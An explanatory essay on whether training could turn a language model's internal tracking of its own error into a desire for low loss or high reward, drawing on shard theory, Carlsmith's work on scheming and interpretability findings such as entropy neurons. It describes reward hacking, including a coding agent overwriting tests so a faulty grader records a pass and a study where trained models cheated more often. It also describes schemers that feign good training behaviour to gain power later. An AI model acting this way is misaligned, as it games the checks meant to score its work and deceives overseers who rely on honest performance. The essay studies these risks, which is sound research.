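# Could training gradually turn a network's tracking of its own error into a desire for low loss?

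## What is the difference between tracking loss and wanting low loss?

Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that later outputs score better. A score that measures error is called the loss, and lower is better. This procedure doesn't require the network to have any attitude towards the loss, or even to contain information about it. But an estimate of how wrong a prediction is likely to be can help a network predict, and trained networks often carry signals of this kind. One question in AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems end up with the aims their developers intended, is whether training could gradually strengthen such a signal until the network treats low loss as a goal and pursues it even at the expense of the task.

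Tracking loss and wanting low loss differ more than they seem to in ordinary speech. A barometer tracks air pressure without preferring fine weather. To see what a system would need beyond tracking to count as wanting low loss, it helps to start with what the loss is and how training uses it.

### Loss and the gradient step

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.443, 0.328, 0.148 and 0.081.

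The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.443, or about 0.81, and if it is "that", the loss is about 2.51. Weighting each possible loss by its probability gives 1.21, which is the expected loss if the four probabilities are accurate. So a network could calculate its expected loss from its own prediction, without access to the answer.

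Training then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each score moved slightly. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the formula in its preliminaries. Take the predicted probabilities and subtract 1 from the entry for the word that came next. With "all" as the answer, the gradient is −0.557 for "all" and 0.328, 0.148 and 0.081 for the other three. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the score for "all" rises and the rest fall. Subtracting the full gradient from the scores would raise the probability of "all" from 0.443 to 0.638 and cut the loss from 0.81 to 0.45. In real training, the step is much smaller and changes the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight affected the loss.

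The loss is computed outside the network, after the prediction, and is never an input to it. It affects the network only by changing the weights, and it doesn't change any weight that had no influence on it. Training then moves on to the next word and supplies the true text so far, whatever the model predicted. The standard name for this is teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin).

### What a circuit is

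For a loss signal to "get stronger", something inside the network must get stronger. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, where a feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something identifiable. Its example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which some units respond to curves at a particular angle. The connections to such a unit from simpler curve detectors are strongly positive along the line of the curve, so the unit becomes active when the earlier units fire in the right arrangement. The researchers also found that units for circles and spirals take the curve detectors' output as input.

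A loss-tracking circuit would be one whose activity varies with the model's expected or recent error. The same two questions apply to it: what drives its activity, and what the rest of the network does with the result. Researchers can answer the first without answering the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information present in network activations, and urges caution about what to conclude from the presence of information alone.

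The word "circuit" also suggests a more self-contained mechanism than researchers usually find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that disabling the components identified as one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit does. "Loss-tracking circuit" is therefore best read as the name of a function, and the weights that carry it out may also do many other things.

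### From loss to reward

Next-token training works because the right answer is always on file. For many things that developers want from a model, such as a working program or a helpful reply, no single right answer exists. Reinforcement learning replaces the answer with a judgement. The model produces an output by sampling from its own probabilities, a grader (an automated process that scores outputs) returns a number, the reward, and training makes the output more or less likely accordingly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of the update as

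Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the prompt and the text so far) and a for the action the model took. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely in this situation. Ψ is how good the action turned out to be, usually relative to an average. Suppose a model writes four programs and one passes its tests, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 leaves +0.75 for the program that passed and −0.25 for each of the others. The gradient term assigns credit by determining which internal computations the reward will strengthen or weaken. This can be imprecise. In several common algorithms, as Lambert explains, every token of an output gets the same credit, so an idle remark in a successful answer gets the same multiplier as the decisive step.

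Writers on this subject use "loss" and "reward" interchangeably, which is reasonable for a single update. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token training is a special case of the reinforcement rule. Suppose the model samples one word and receives a reward of 1 divided by that word's probability if the word is correct, and nothing otherwise. In the example above, the reward for "all" would be 1/0.443, or 2.26. The model samples "all" 44.3% of the time, so the average push towards it is 0.443 × 2.26 = 1, the same as in next-token training. An argument about which computations an update strengthens can therefore often apply to both settings.

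*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that under this translation the contexts remain teacher-forced, so the model's choice of word still has no effect on the text it meets next. In reinforcement learning, a model's earlier words and actions make up much of the situation it faces later, so it has opportunities to influence that situation.

The word "loss" can also be misleading in reinforcement learning. Programmers usually implement the update by minimizing a quantity that the code labels "loss", but that quantity is designed to produce the right gradient, and a low value does not mean that the model did well. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of wanting low loss is wanting high reward.

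### Five rungs

Between a signal that tracks error and a desire for low loss there are intermediate stages. They form a ladder with five rungs.

1. A signal inside the network varies with the expected error. It might be high before a lottery number and low before the last word of a proverb. Nothing need follow from it.
2. The network uses the signal to adjust its output, for instance by spreading probability over more tokens when the signal is high.
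3. An internal process compares candidate outputs, predicts the loss of each and keeps the one with the lower figure.
4. The system chooses actions in the world because they lower the loss. A chatbot scored on predicting a user's replies might steer the conversation towards small talk, where replies are easy to guess.
5. The system values low loss for its own sake, whether or not anything else comes of it.

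The second rung needs only a reflex that lowers confidence when the signal rises, but the third needs a search through possible outputs for one with low predicted loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. It calls a network of this kind a mesa-optimizer when training produces it, and calls the network's internal objective the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective that the training process uses. On the third rung the mesa-objective would be predicted loss, but the search would cover only the network's own next output. A loss-seeking motive, meaning a disposition to choose whatever is expected to lower the loss even when that departs from the task, appears only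 on the fourth rung and above.

The gradual-amplification hypothesis says that ordinary training can take a network from tracking its own error to wanting low loss through small steps that each lower the training loss. The first step is easy to believe. Suppose that on hard passages a network gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but each turns out to be right half the time. Its average loss on those passages is about 1.20. If an error signal moves both probabilities to 0.5, the average loss falls to 0.69, so gradient descent would tend to connect the signal to the output.

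The hypothesis requires every step from tracking loss to wanting low loss to reduce the loss. This is demanding because gradient descent follows the slope at the network's current weights and can't reach for a better design that lies beyond a worse one. It is therefore not enough that a network at a later stage would score well. For a network to move from comparing outputs internally to acting on the world, training must include situations in which its actions change the loss. The last step, from seeking low loss as a means to valuing it as an end, may not change the network's behaviour during training at all. In that case both kinds of network get the same loss, so the loss can't favour either. The shard argument disputes an earlier step, on the ground that training mostly strengthens computations about the task rather than about loss or reward.

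### What would count as evidence of a motive

Low training loss is very weak evidence about what a network wants, because every successfully trained network achieves it, including networks that contain no estimate of loss. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general point with a bottle cap. Somebody designed the cap to keep water in the bottle, and it does so reliably, but the cap itself isn't optimizing for that result, because no process inside it searches for ways to keep water in.

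Even when a system pursues a goal, good scores don't show what that goal is. In another of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward in every training maze. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors can show which one the agent learned to pursue. Low loss is like the colour red in this example. It accompanies success at the task wherever the scoring works, so a record of success cannot show whether the system is aiming at the task or at the score.

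The remedy is to look at cases where getting a high score and doing the task require different actions. One definition from the debate about reward uses such cases. It calls a model a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Earning a high total reward is not sufficient. For example, a coding agent might have to choose between repairing a program when a faulty grader will record a failure, and leaving the program broken but overwriting the tests so that the grader records a pass.

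| | Low loss or high reward | High loss or low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Ordinary success, which fits either motive | The choice of a model that aims at the task |
| Task not done | The choice of a model that aims at the score | Ordinary failure |

A model has a loss-seeking motive if it reliably chooses low loss when it can have either low loss or the work that loss was meant to score, but not both. This is hard to test in a pure predictor, because doing its task well is nearly the same as getting low loss. A model that reproduces a misprint in its source text, for example, has predicted the text correctly. An experimenter would have to break the scoring to separate the two, perhaps with a faulty program that records zero loss whenever the output contains a certain symbol. Even then, "low loss" could mean either the number that the training computer stores or a close match between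 prediction and text, and a model that wanted the close match would ignore the fault.

A positive result could mislead if the fault had been there throughout training, because ordinary gradient steps would have made the symbol a habit without any estimate of loss. The choice therefore has to be new to the model. A better test is to also move the fault to a different symbol, tell the model, and check whether it switches to that symbol. A negative result shows little if the model lacks situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training and of how training works, because it may not recognise which option gives low loss.

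The test concerns only choices, so a model could meet the definition without explicitly representing reward. Hubinger and colleagues instead define optimization by internal structure, regardless of behaviour. Both kinds of evidence count for the fourth rung, since it requires that the system act *because* the action lowers the loss. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers raise or suppress the model's internal estimate of loss, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether its choice changes.

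None of this yet separates the fourth rung from the fifth. An agent values something terminally when it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally when it wants it as a means to something else. One student may want high marks for their own sake and another because medical schools require them, yet their exam scripts may look the same. AI systems could differ in the same way. A reward-on-the-episode seeker terminally values the reward for the current stretch of training. A schemer pursues that reward only because doing well in training helps it gain power for some later goal. Both would choose the score over the task while training lasts. An experimenter could try to separate them by announcing that the grader will still compute a score, but that nobody will read it and no update will follow. If the model believes the announcement, a schemer no longer has a reason to want the score, but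 a reward-on-the-episode seeker still does.

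## Does "not directly selected for" mean "cannot arise"?

The best-known argument against a trained desire for reward comes from shard theory. On this view, a trained system's values are a collection of "shards", pieces of decision-making that past training strengthened and that particular situations activate. Proponents set out the argument in 2022 with the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby and friends are good company. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the button mostly strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, because those are what the robot's network is running at the time.

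### The premises and what they support

At its strongest, the argument has six premises.

1. Reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. It does not arrive as something for the network to enjoy or pursue.
2. Those computations mostly concern the task, such as pizza, rubbish or the way out of a maze.
3. Training extends existing computations more easily than it creates unrelated ones. The most direct way to become a reward-seeker is therefore to make some decisions for the sake of reward already.
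4. Selection for reward is equally selection for everything that always accompanies it, such as the colour red in the mazes where every door is red.
5. Selection for something need not produce a creature that wants it. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), and humans use contraception.
6. An agent that already cares about its task, and understands its training, has a reason to avoid the reward button. Pressing it would turn the agent into one that cares about the button and neglects the rubbish.

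Proponents concluded that "training selects for reward" does not by itself explain why an agent would want reward, but they did not claim that such an agent is impossible. They expected generally intelligent agents to have some values concerning reward, though these would be weaker than their other values and form later. Their main evidence came from humans. They guessed that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza with no actual pizza than eat a pizza and feel no pleasure.

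Most of the argument also applies to a network that predicts text, since low loss accompanies accurate prediction just as reward accompanies a tidy room. Only the premise about avoiding the button doesn't apply, because a network under teacher forcing can't influence the text it trains on next.

The claim that training does not directly select for a wish for low loss rests almost entirely on premise 4. But when wanting low loss and merely predicting well produce the same loss, the loss favours neither. Premises 1 to 3 add that early training is more likely to strengthen computations about the text. They leave open what later training might do, or what would happen if a small subnetwork that cared about loss were present from the start. Premise 5 means that we can't infer wanting from selection, but it doesn't show that wanting is absent.

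The argument supports "cannot arise" only with two further claims: that gradient descent cannot build a loss-directed computation where none exists, and that it builds and keeps only what the loss itself favours.

### What evolution can show

Writers disagree about premise 5. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends it with a hypothetical offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that promotes the fitness of your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Anyone who wanted fitness above all should be delighted, but the essay describes the offer as unattractive. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's own measure. That may well be true, but the shard argument depends only on what humans want, not on what they achieved. The offer is better evidence of what they want, even if many people do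 strongly desire thriving grandchildren.

In evolution, selection for something can fail to produce a wish for it, but a wish can also arise without selection for its object. In *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) notes that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected creatures by the consequences of their actions a trillion years on. Yet some humans do try to influence the world on that timescale. This shows that "not selected for" doesn't imply "cannot arise", but it is weak evidence about how easily a network would form such aims, because humans probably needed language and a good deal of reflection to do so.

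### Can training build what isn't there yet?

A critic of the shard argument raised this problem in 2022 with the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If gradient descent only strengthens the thoughts a network already has, a network that tracks statistical associations between words should never start to think about what the words mean, but GPT-3 apparently did.

The proponents accepted that training does more than rearrange existing thoughts. Each step depends on the current weights, but many steps can produce features that were absent at the start, as when an image classifier is trained from random weights. They argued that these will be features the task requires. For example, an agent might get reward for leaving a maze. An update computed over a batch of mazes has to make "go right" more likely where the exit is on the right, but not where a wall is on the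 right. No change to the weights can do this unless the network distinguishes exits from walls, so training builds features that represent the layout. Nothing similar requires the network to represent the register, the place in a computer's memory that stores the reward.

The GPT-3 example defeats any version of the argument that relies on a network containing no loss-directed computation now, because that is a poor reason to think it will contain none after a million more training steps. The reply explains well which features to expect, but it assumes that information about the scoring wouldn't help the agent to score. This is true in the maze, where reward and exits coincide.

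This stops being true when the scoring is slightly wrong. Suppose a grader fails 5 out of every 100 correct programs because they don't print a certain line. A model that only tries to write correct programs earns at most 95 points, while one that also accounts for this error can earn 100. Training now has to build a feature about the grader to separate the programs that pass from those that fail, for the same reason that it had to build one for exits. The critic's general point was that reward and task coincide only if the scoring is perfect, and where it isn't, a policy of choosing whatever will probably earn reward tends to beat one of trying to do the task. The higher reward is then a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find that policy.

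The proponents answered that an agent learns only from what it tries. In their example, all of an agent's past rewards came from raspberries, worth 1 each, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, no update will draw it towards blueberries, and a far-sighted agent might stay out on purpose to protect its liking for raspberries. Another participant objected that an agent that could foresee the update's effects could also foresee the 100 points, and would go and get them.

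Whichever of them is right about blueberries, the example involves a single large reward that an agent can avoid, whereas a model encounters a grader's small errors during its ordinary work. The critic's point is therefore strong for reinforcement learning with imperfect graders. It is much weaker for next-token prediction. Exploration isn't an obstacle there, since the network receives the same text whatever it does, but there is also hardly any gap between score and task for a loss-seeking network to exploit. Even where the gap exists, a feature that represents the grader is not yet a desire for reward, and a model that has only acquired the habit of printing the extra line gets the same 100 points.

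### What training directly pressures

"Cannot arise" also depends on the claim that training produces only what the loss favours. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical counterexample. Developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes and compute its reward when the time is up. The model could learn the goal "maximize gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "maximize gold coins over all time". Suppose both goals earn the same reward, and gradient descent settles on the second because it is in some sense simpler.

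Carlsmith prefers to say that training did not *directly pressure* the model to have the longer-term goal, though one could also say that training selected for it. Events after the ten minutes had no effect on the gradients, so training would not have corrected a model that ignored them. The goal came from something else about the training process. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for whatever feedback signal produces the gradients, so the distinction applies equally to a predictor and its loss.

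A trait can be under direct selection pressure even when it doesn't seem to be. If the simpler goal frees some of the network's capacity for finding coins, a model with that goal will collect more coins, so training will select for the goal directly. Which traits arise also depends on the training algorithm. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day counts as a separate episode, so nothing seems to reward generosity, and simple policy-gradient methods do learn to take the point. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, sometimes learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. The agent received more points on days after a generous choice, and Q-learning attributed the extra points to the current day's generosity.

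A wish for low loss is an unusual case under this distinction because gradients respond directly to loss, whereas a goal about coins next year concerns something they can't respond to. So training directly selects for anything the wish leads a network to do that lowers its training loss. It doesn't directly select for preferring low loss over the task, as long as no training example makes the two conflict. Such a preference would have to arise indirectly, as a by-product, through a tie, through a bias towards simple solutions, or by reuse of a concept the network has already learned.

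### By-products

An update strengthens many things at once, and some of them may contribute nothing to the result. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) gives an example. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat in this way, and that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated 28% of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, removed the instruction from the prompts, and trained the model on these prompts and solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training.

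The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. In 32% of the examples, it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it identified a test as wrong. The shard argument's proponents counted the result as support for their premise that training strengthens the computations behind an outcome. It does support that premise, but it also shows how the same mechanism can produce a tendency that no training example displayed.

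Two details limit what we can conclude from this result. The training was supervised, with the loss covering every token of the example, so the model learned the test-minded reasoning directly and only the cheating was a by-product. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training, though still more than after training that left the instruction in place.

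By-products can also spread well beyond the trained task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became misaligned across a broad range of questions after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It is unclear how robust such changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent reversal of misalignment by a few good examples depended largely on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could be repeatedly pushed into and out of misalignment.

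A desire for low loss could arise as a by-product only if some computation directed at loss were active while the network produced good outputs. A model that reasons in words about its tests can easily meet this condition. For a plain predictor, the obvious candidate is its estimate of its own error, but that estimate only adjusts the network's confidence, so strengthening it makes the network better calibrated. An update could strengthen the estimate as a motive only if the estimate already influenced choices between actions. The gradual-amplification hypothesis has to explain how it would come to do so.

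### Ties

Several different solutions often fit the training data equally well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as a fundamental problem for reward models, the networks that learn to imitate human judgements of quality, because many different reward models can fit the same judgements even with unlimited data. The same ambiguity applies to motives. A network that wants low loss could survive training simply because that desire doesn't make it perform worse on the training data.

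Some writers go further and argue from the number of possible goals. A model could scheme for the sake of paperclips, staples or countless other long-term goals, whereas a well-behaved model needs a fairly specific goal, so training should usually produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same reasoning would lead us to expect networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, which is false. Carlsmith also doubts the strict version of the argument. Even if schemers outnumbered other models by 2^100 to 1, 100 gradient steps would be enough to overcome the difference if each could rule out half the remaining models, and large training runs have far more steps than that. Carlsmith still gives some weight to a looser version, in which scheming is worth taking seriously because so many different goals would lead to it.

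Gradient descent can halve the set of candidate models at each of the 100 steps only if the models differ in loss. Exact ties may be rare, however, since a network that spends some of its capacity on thinking about its loss has less left for predicting the text. Even if this raised its loss only slightly, gradient descent would tend to remove the habit over billions of predictions.

The counting argument gives even less support to the idea that a network would come to value low loss for its own sake. That is a single goal, and Carlsmith places the reward-on-the-episode seeker among the models that need a specific goal. If the number of possible goals matters at all, it favours models that pursue low loss as a means to one of the many other things they might want. A tie also explains only how a motive could persist once something else had produced it.

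### Simplicity

A preference for simple solutions could break a tie. Carlsmith separates two ways this might work. Simplicity may help a network score well, because a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other purposes. Or gradient descent may favour simple solutions regardless of the score, much as it might fit a row of dots with a straight line rather than an elaborate curve. Only the second would strictly be an indirect route, because in the first, training selects simple solutions for lowering the loss.

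Low loss looks like a simple goal, but its simplicity is probably only a tiny advantage. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* reports that Hubinger and other co-authors consider "minimize next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Suppose a network has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Specifying one takes at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith adds that if simplicity dominated, we should expect models to acquire goals unrelated to their training. A model trained to collect gold coins might want to maximize hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal.

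These comparisons are between networks that have goals. A plain predictor may have none, in which case the relevant comparison is between predicting the next word and predicting it *in order to* get low loss. The second requires everything the first does, plus a representation of the goal and a process for working out how to achieve it. Simplicity would favour a wish for low loss only if the wish replaced something more complicated, such as a large collection of separate habits for pleasing different graders. That is conceivable in reinforcement learning over many kinds of task, but it is harder to see what the wish would replace in a network that only predicts text.

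### Reuse of a learned concept

Hubinger and others have described a simpler way for a network to acquire a goal. A network that already represents a concept needs only a "pointer" to pursue it, meaning a connection that in effect directs the rest of the network toward that concept. Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be much harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts needs little extra machinery to pursue either one.

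Language models are trained on a lot of text about machine learning, so they probably have concepts of loss and reward before any reinforcement learning begins. The proponents of the shard argument later accepted that this weakens premise 2. There is also some evidence that a model's existing representations influence what further training does to it. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on their test questions before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that training redirects existing representations, but it doesn't show that any concept became a goal.

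For a network to reuse its concept of loss in a desire for low loss, training updates would have to connect that concept to the network's choices. Even if the connection is easy to form, something in training has to favor it. An imperfect grader could do this, because the network could then score better by thinking about the grader. Text prediction mostly trains the network to use the concept for a different purpose, continuing passages about machine learning.

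A desire formed this way might also be unrelated to the network's tracking of its own error. The concept of loss that a network learns from textbooks could be separate from the internal signal that rises before a difficult word, just as a person can understand the word "cortisol" without noticing when their own level is high. The network could then come to want low loss without any change to its loss-tracking circuit. The gradual-amplification hypothesis requires the concept and the signal to be connected, so that the network treats a rise in the signal as a sign of the high loss it wants to avoid.

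## Do trained networks track their own expected error?

The gradual-amplification hypothesis starts from a signal inside the network that rises before a word that is hard to predict and falls before an easy one. Predicting text already gives the network much of the information it needs for such a signal.

### Entropy as an estimate of loss

In the example of "So long and thanks for", probabilities of 0.443, 0.328, 0.148 and 0.081 gave an expected loss of 1.21. The formula behind that figure is

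H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to word i. H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. It is 0 when one word has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum (ln 4, or 1.39, for four words) when every word is equally likely.

Entropy equals expected loss if the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each word comes next. When a calibrated network outputs these four probabilities, the word with probability 0.443 comes next 44.3% of the time, and likewise for the other three, so the average loss must be 1.21.

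If the network is overconfident, the estimate is too low. Earlier we had a network that gives one word 0.9 and another 0.1, though each is right half the time. Its entropy is 0.33 and its average loss is 1.20. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use an exact expression for this gap when there are two possible outcomes:

average loss − H(p) = (p* − p) · H′(p)

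Here p is the predicted probability of one outcome, p* is its true probability, and H′(p) is the slope of the entropy curve at p. In the example, this gives −0.4 × −2.20 = 0.88, the whole gap. A network can track its loss well and still predict badly, because the slope is zero at p = 0.5. A predictor that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question estimates its own loss perfectly, even if the answer is always yes.

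Gollakota and colleagues prove that a separate circuit can estimate the loss more accurately than entropy only if the predictor is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the circuit can pick out. Suppose a circuit detects that the network's loss on legal documents is higher than its entropy. Then the network's probabilities on legal documents are systematically wrong, and correcting them would lower the loss. The same reasoning applies to networks built with a second output for predicting the loss. If the second output predicts the loss much better than entropy does, the first output could be improved. The proof covers problems with two outcomes, though many of the results extend to more.

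Training on prediction tends to make a network use any extra information about its errors to improve its predictions. Late in training, its best estimate of its own loss may therefore be little more than its confidence in those predictions, which would limit what a loss-tracking circuit could add.

### Expected loss, realized loss and the number in the computer

Entropy is available before the next word arrives, but the realized loss isn't. If the next word is "that", the loss is 2.51, or 1.30 more than expected, and the network couldn't have registered this when it made the prediction. Under teacher forcing, however, "that" becomes part of the input at the next position. Language models can use intermediate activations from earlier positions there, so a circuit could in principle use them to estimate how surprising the word was. It couldn't use the final probabilities, because they don't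 feed back into the network.

The training loss is different again, and the network never receives it. When a finished model reads a document for a user, the entropy of its predictions rises and falls just as it did in training, even if nothing calculates a loss. Such a signal therefore carries information about how predictable the text is. A network would also need situational awareness to connect the signal with a training process.

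### How close the match is

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured both quantities in four models trained only on next-token prediction, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. They used 500 long books and 500 long scientific documents. At several points in each document, they gave the model some of the preceding text and compared its entropy over the next 32 tokens with its loss on the tokens that followed. The loss exceeded the entropy by zero to four percent. If a model's entropy averaged 2.00, its loss averaged between 2.00 and 2.08. The gap stayed this small with either 16 tokens or about 100 kilobytes of earlier text, even though the longer context cut the entropy by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token (one bit is 0.69 in the units used above).

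This is good evidence that entropy accurately estimates loss on average, but Lufkin and colleagues warn that it isn't a test of calibration. A model that was too confident on half the passages and too hesitant on the other half could show no gap. The measurement also covers only the output. It doesn't identify anything inside the network that carries the estimate, so it doesn't show that any network is on the first rung.

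The match is worse on text that a model writes itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy at each step with the same model's loss on human continuations. The two should stay equal, but the entropy rose as the model's text grew longer. Networks train on human text, so small mistakes in their own text leave them continuing text unlike what they trained on, and they make more mistakes. Scale helped very little with prose. At the rate the researchers consider typical, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster with scale for programs.

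Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, instead lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text. In the largest models, the entropy ended up too low. The entropy identity therefore describes a pure predictor on human text much better than it describes a chatbot.

### Neurons that turn confidence down

An outsider can calculate the output's entropy even if nothing in the network uses that quantity. The second rung requires some part of the network to adjust the output's confidence, and researchers have found neurons that do this.

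The mechanism depends on the last two steps of a language model's calculation. A normalization step divides the model's working state, a long list of numbers, by the list's spread, and then a matrix converts the result into a score for each token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which earlier researchers had noticed because they have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix ignores. They still increase the list's spread, so the normalization step divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

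In the toy example, halving the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.443, 0.328, 0.148 and 0.081 to 0.349, 0.300, 0.201 and 0.149. The order is the same, so "all" is still the most likely, but the entropy rises from 1.21 to 1.34.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the normalization step's divisor held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

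Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge. When a passage repeats an earlier sequence, a model tends to become very confident that the repetition will continue, so its loss is large if the pattern breaks. The neurons lower this confidence, which raises the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong.

This is the clearest case of the second rung. The evidence comes from interventions, and the quantity involved is token loss. But it is only a reflex and doesn't compare possible outputs.

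A more diffuse signal appears in the middle layers. As a model reads a sentence, its working state traces a path. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that this path bends more sharply before tokens with high entropy in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. The correlation peaks at about 0.15, so bending accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation was very weak at first and rose sharply around 0.7% of the way through training.

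The researchers also nudged the model's state at single tokens. Nudges in directions the path was already moving changed the entropy along with the bend, while nudges of the same size in unrelated directions had no such effect. This shows that the output depends on the geometry, but not that the network uses the bend as an estimate of error, since easy predictions may simply produce straight paths. I would therefore put the finding on the first rung. Training small models to keep the path straighter modestly lowered their entropy without making their loss worse, which suggests that the bend is closer to confidence than to error.

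### Uncertainty about the answer

Token loss does not always indicate whether an answer is correct. If a pupil's notebook has given 7 × 8 as 54 five times, a good text predictor will assign a high probability to 54 the sixth time, and will get a low loss if the pupil repeats the mistake. A model can also spread its probability across many wordings of the same answer, so that its expected token loss is high even though it has no uncertainty about the content.

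The self-estimates also differ. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theory of loss prediction to the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the four-word prediction, the expected 0–1 loss of choosing "all" is 1 − 0.443 = 0.557, while the expected token loss is 1.21.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signals of uncertainty about answers. For each of a set of words that express doubt or certainty, they found the direction in the model's intermediate state that makes the model more likely to say that word. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get one axis for each of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. With these axes, they could follow a model's uncertainty token by token as it reasoned.

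Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, a model's position at the end of its reasoning, multiplied by its average entropy during that reasoning, predicted wrong answers better than established methods did. This result is a correlation, but pushing models along the axes could also make them hesitate and lose confidence, even on simple questions.

Intervening on these directions changes the model's behaviour, which is a second-rung effect, though it involves doubt about an answer rather than token loss. I'm less sure that the change comes from an estimate of error. The directions are derived from words for doubt, so pushing a model along them may make its language more hesitant without changing any judgement of whether the answer is right.

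### Reward errors in a model trained on text

Reinforcement learning has its own notion of error. An agent estimates the value of its situation, meaning the reward it can expect from there on, and revises the estimate as events unfold. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the size of the surprise:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If an agent expected 6 points, receives nothing, and arrives somewhere from which it expects 9, then with no discount its TD error is +3.

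Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B, which had learned only to predict text. Their prompt described a small game and told the model to maximize its reward. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose left or right twice and received points. It scored well above chance and often found the best strategy, but an 8-billion-parameter version didn't.

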